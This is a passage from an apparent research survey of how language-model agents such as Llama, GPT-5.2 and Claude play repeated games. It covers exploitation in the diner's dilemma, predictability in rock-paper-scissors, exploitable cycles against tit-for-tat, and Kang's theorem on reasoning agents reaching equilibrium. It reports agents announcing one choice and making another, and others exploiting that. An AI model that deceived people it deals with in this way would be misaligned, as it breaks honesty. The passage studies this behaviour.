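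The clearest exploitation happened in the diner's dilemma, where the group splits the bill equally. The reported payoffs fit a simple rule. If k of the five players order the expensive meal, each of them earns 8 − 1.2k, and each player who orders the cheap meal earns 3 − 1.2k. In any round, players who order the expensive meal earn 5 points more than those who order the cheap one, but everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. The table shows what happened to a single Llama agent that announced first.

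| Other four players | Llama's average | Others' average | Llama's deficit after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 26.0 |

These averages would result if the others always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, lowered Llama's average to 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

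Under Ueda's rule for games of this kind, a player cooperates only if everyone else cooperated in the previous round. Following it would have kept Llama within 5 points of each opponent. The gaps that Shi and colleagues measured appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds, although Llama could see what the others had actually ordered.

A test for lying doesn't replace a test for exploitability. Groups of five Llama agents didn't follow 98% of their announcements in this game but earned 2.99 points each, because they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon learned to announce their orders truthfully, but they kept ordering the expensive meal and earned 2 points each.

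### Tests in games without a potential

Several experiments have used games that fail the test for a potential, most often rock-paper-scissors. In these games an agent can protect itself only by being unpredictable, and language models are often predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. If a model chooses rock 90% of the time, the program plays paper and, on average, wins at least 80 more rounds than it loses in every 100. Models with alignment training did worse than base models, which have learned only to predict text. The paper attributes this to how strongly the aligned models favour a single move.

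*String Seed of Thought* (2025) prompts the model to write out a random string and work out its move from that. This made a model's choices random enough to defend it against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs in 100-round matches, although the programs could see the full history and the model couldn't.

Changing the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors shows whether a model has memorised the usual answer, which is to choose each move equally often. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six models play one another for 50 rounds in a version where the equilibrium is to play paper half the time, rock a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. An agent that gave the usual answer would be exploitable in this version.

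*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) matched people and language models, including Gemini models, against 15 programs in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss and got nothing for a tie. Rock-paper-scissors usually gives players no reason to cooperate, but under this scoring, two players who took turns winning would each average 1 point per round, compared with 0.67 if both chose at random. A conditional cooperator could therefore benefit, even though any fixed move loses to another. However, the programs either followed fixed patterns or tried to predict and beat their opponent, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could cooperate safely.

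Some games that look like ordinary cooperation problems also lack a potential. In Affonso's commons dilemma, each player takes between 0 and 50 units from a shared resource, and if the total exceeds 70, everyone gets nothing. With two players, an opponent that takes 50, 30 and 0 units in turn gains 20 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds:

| Opponent takes | Tit-for-tat takes | Opponent's gain |
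|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | −30 |

The game without conversation that Piche and colleagues used has a similar problem. If the two players' claims add up to more than the number of items, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. With ten identical items worth 1 point each to both players, an opponent that repeatedly claims 10, 5 and then 0 items outscores tit-for-tat by 1.67 points every three rounds.

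Neither study looked for such cycles. Only the rock-paper-scissors opponents tried to win by as much as possible. In the games where players gain by cooperating, the opponents were fixed rules, other language models, or learners trained to score points. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language model that reciprocates in the prisoner's dilemma would resist an opponent that builds its lead with a third action.

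### Equilibrium play without special training

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, makes a more optimistic argument about agents that keep a list of strategies the opponent might be using, with a probability for each. At every step, the agent updates these probabilities, picks one strategy at random according to them, and plans the best long-run reply to it. Kang argues that this describes a reasoning language model better than the usual assumption that a player always finds the best reply to all the possible strategies, weighted by their probabilities.

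Choosing a single strategy from the list costs little once the agent is fairly sure. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best possible plan is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the listed strategies. This is the chance that two independent picks would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02.

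In the proof, the agents' predictions become accurate as they observe more play, so each agent's plan becomes nearly optimal against what the others actually do. From some point on, play is therefore close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. Kang proves a similar result for agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

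- Every player reasons in this way and sees all past actions.
- Each player's list is finite and includes the strategy that the opponent is really using.
- Play eventually rules out every wrong strategy that would call for a different plan.
- The game never ends.
- At least one player could commit openly to a fixed action and, once the others gave their best reply, still earn no less than the lowest payoff they could hold it to.

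An adversary can easily break the second assumption by using a strategy that isn't on the list. The last assumption excludes rock-paper-scissors and the C/D/E game. In the C/D/E game, a player that commits to any single action gets nothing against the opponent's best reply, but it could guarantee itself 12/7 by randomising. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a game in which tit-for-tat is especially easy to exploit. It also doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach equilibrium or how much they lose before then.

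Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games. Each condition had 20 matches of at least 200 rounds. The first version of the agent chose actions directly, with its reasoning switched off. The second predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it. The third picked a likely opponent strategy from a list and simulated possible replies, as in the theorem. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200, as a range across the five games.

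| | Direct choice | Predict, then reply | Infer a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A cooperative pattern described in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs learned from noisy rewards | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row is a weak test, because mutual defection counts as an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Planning ahead makes a large difference in the second row, but the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the agents to expect it from the opponent. The agents could carry out a cooperative plan they were given, which is easier than finding one. "Without special training" is accurate, since the model's parameters never changed, but the third version also relied on a supplied list of strategies and a procedure for simulating them.

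Two of the five games have no potential function. In one, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. In the other, a helper decides whether to support someone who may stop working. The players have unequal roles in both games, so a limit on one player's lead over the other would mean little.

Reaching an equilibrium doesn't make an agent unexploitable either. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. The cooperative pattern is to punish a defection for three rounds and then return to cooperation. If an agent followed this rule exactly, a constant defector's lead over it would grow by 10 points every four rounds without limit, although the defector would average only 1.25 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

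An agent that infers its opponent's strategy could notice that the opponent always defects and stop cooperating. But an agent that gives the best reply to the strategy it infers can be extorted, like the frozen in-context learners that Weis and colleagues exploited. Kang's agents played only against copies of themselves, so the experiments didn't test whether they could be extorted.
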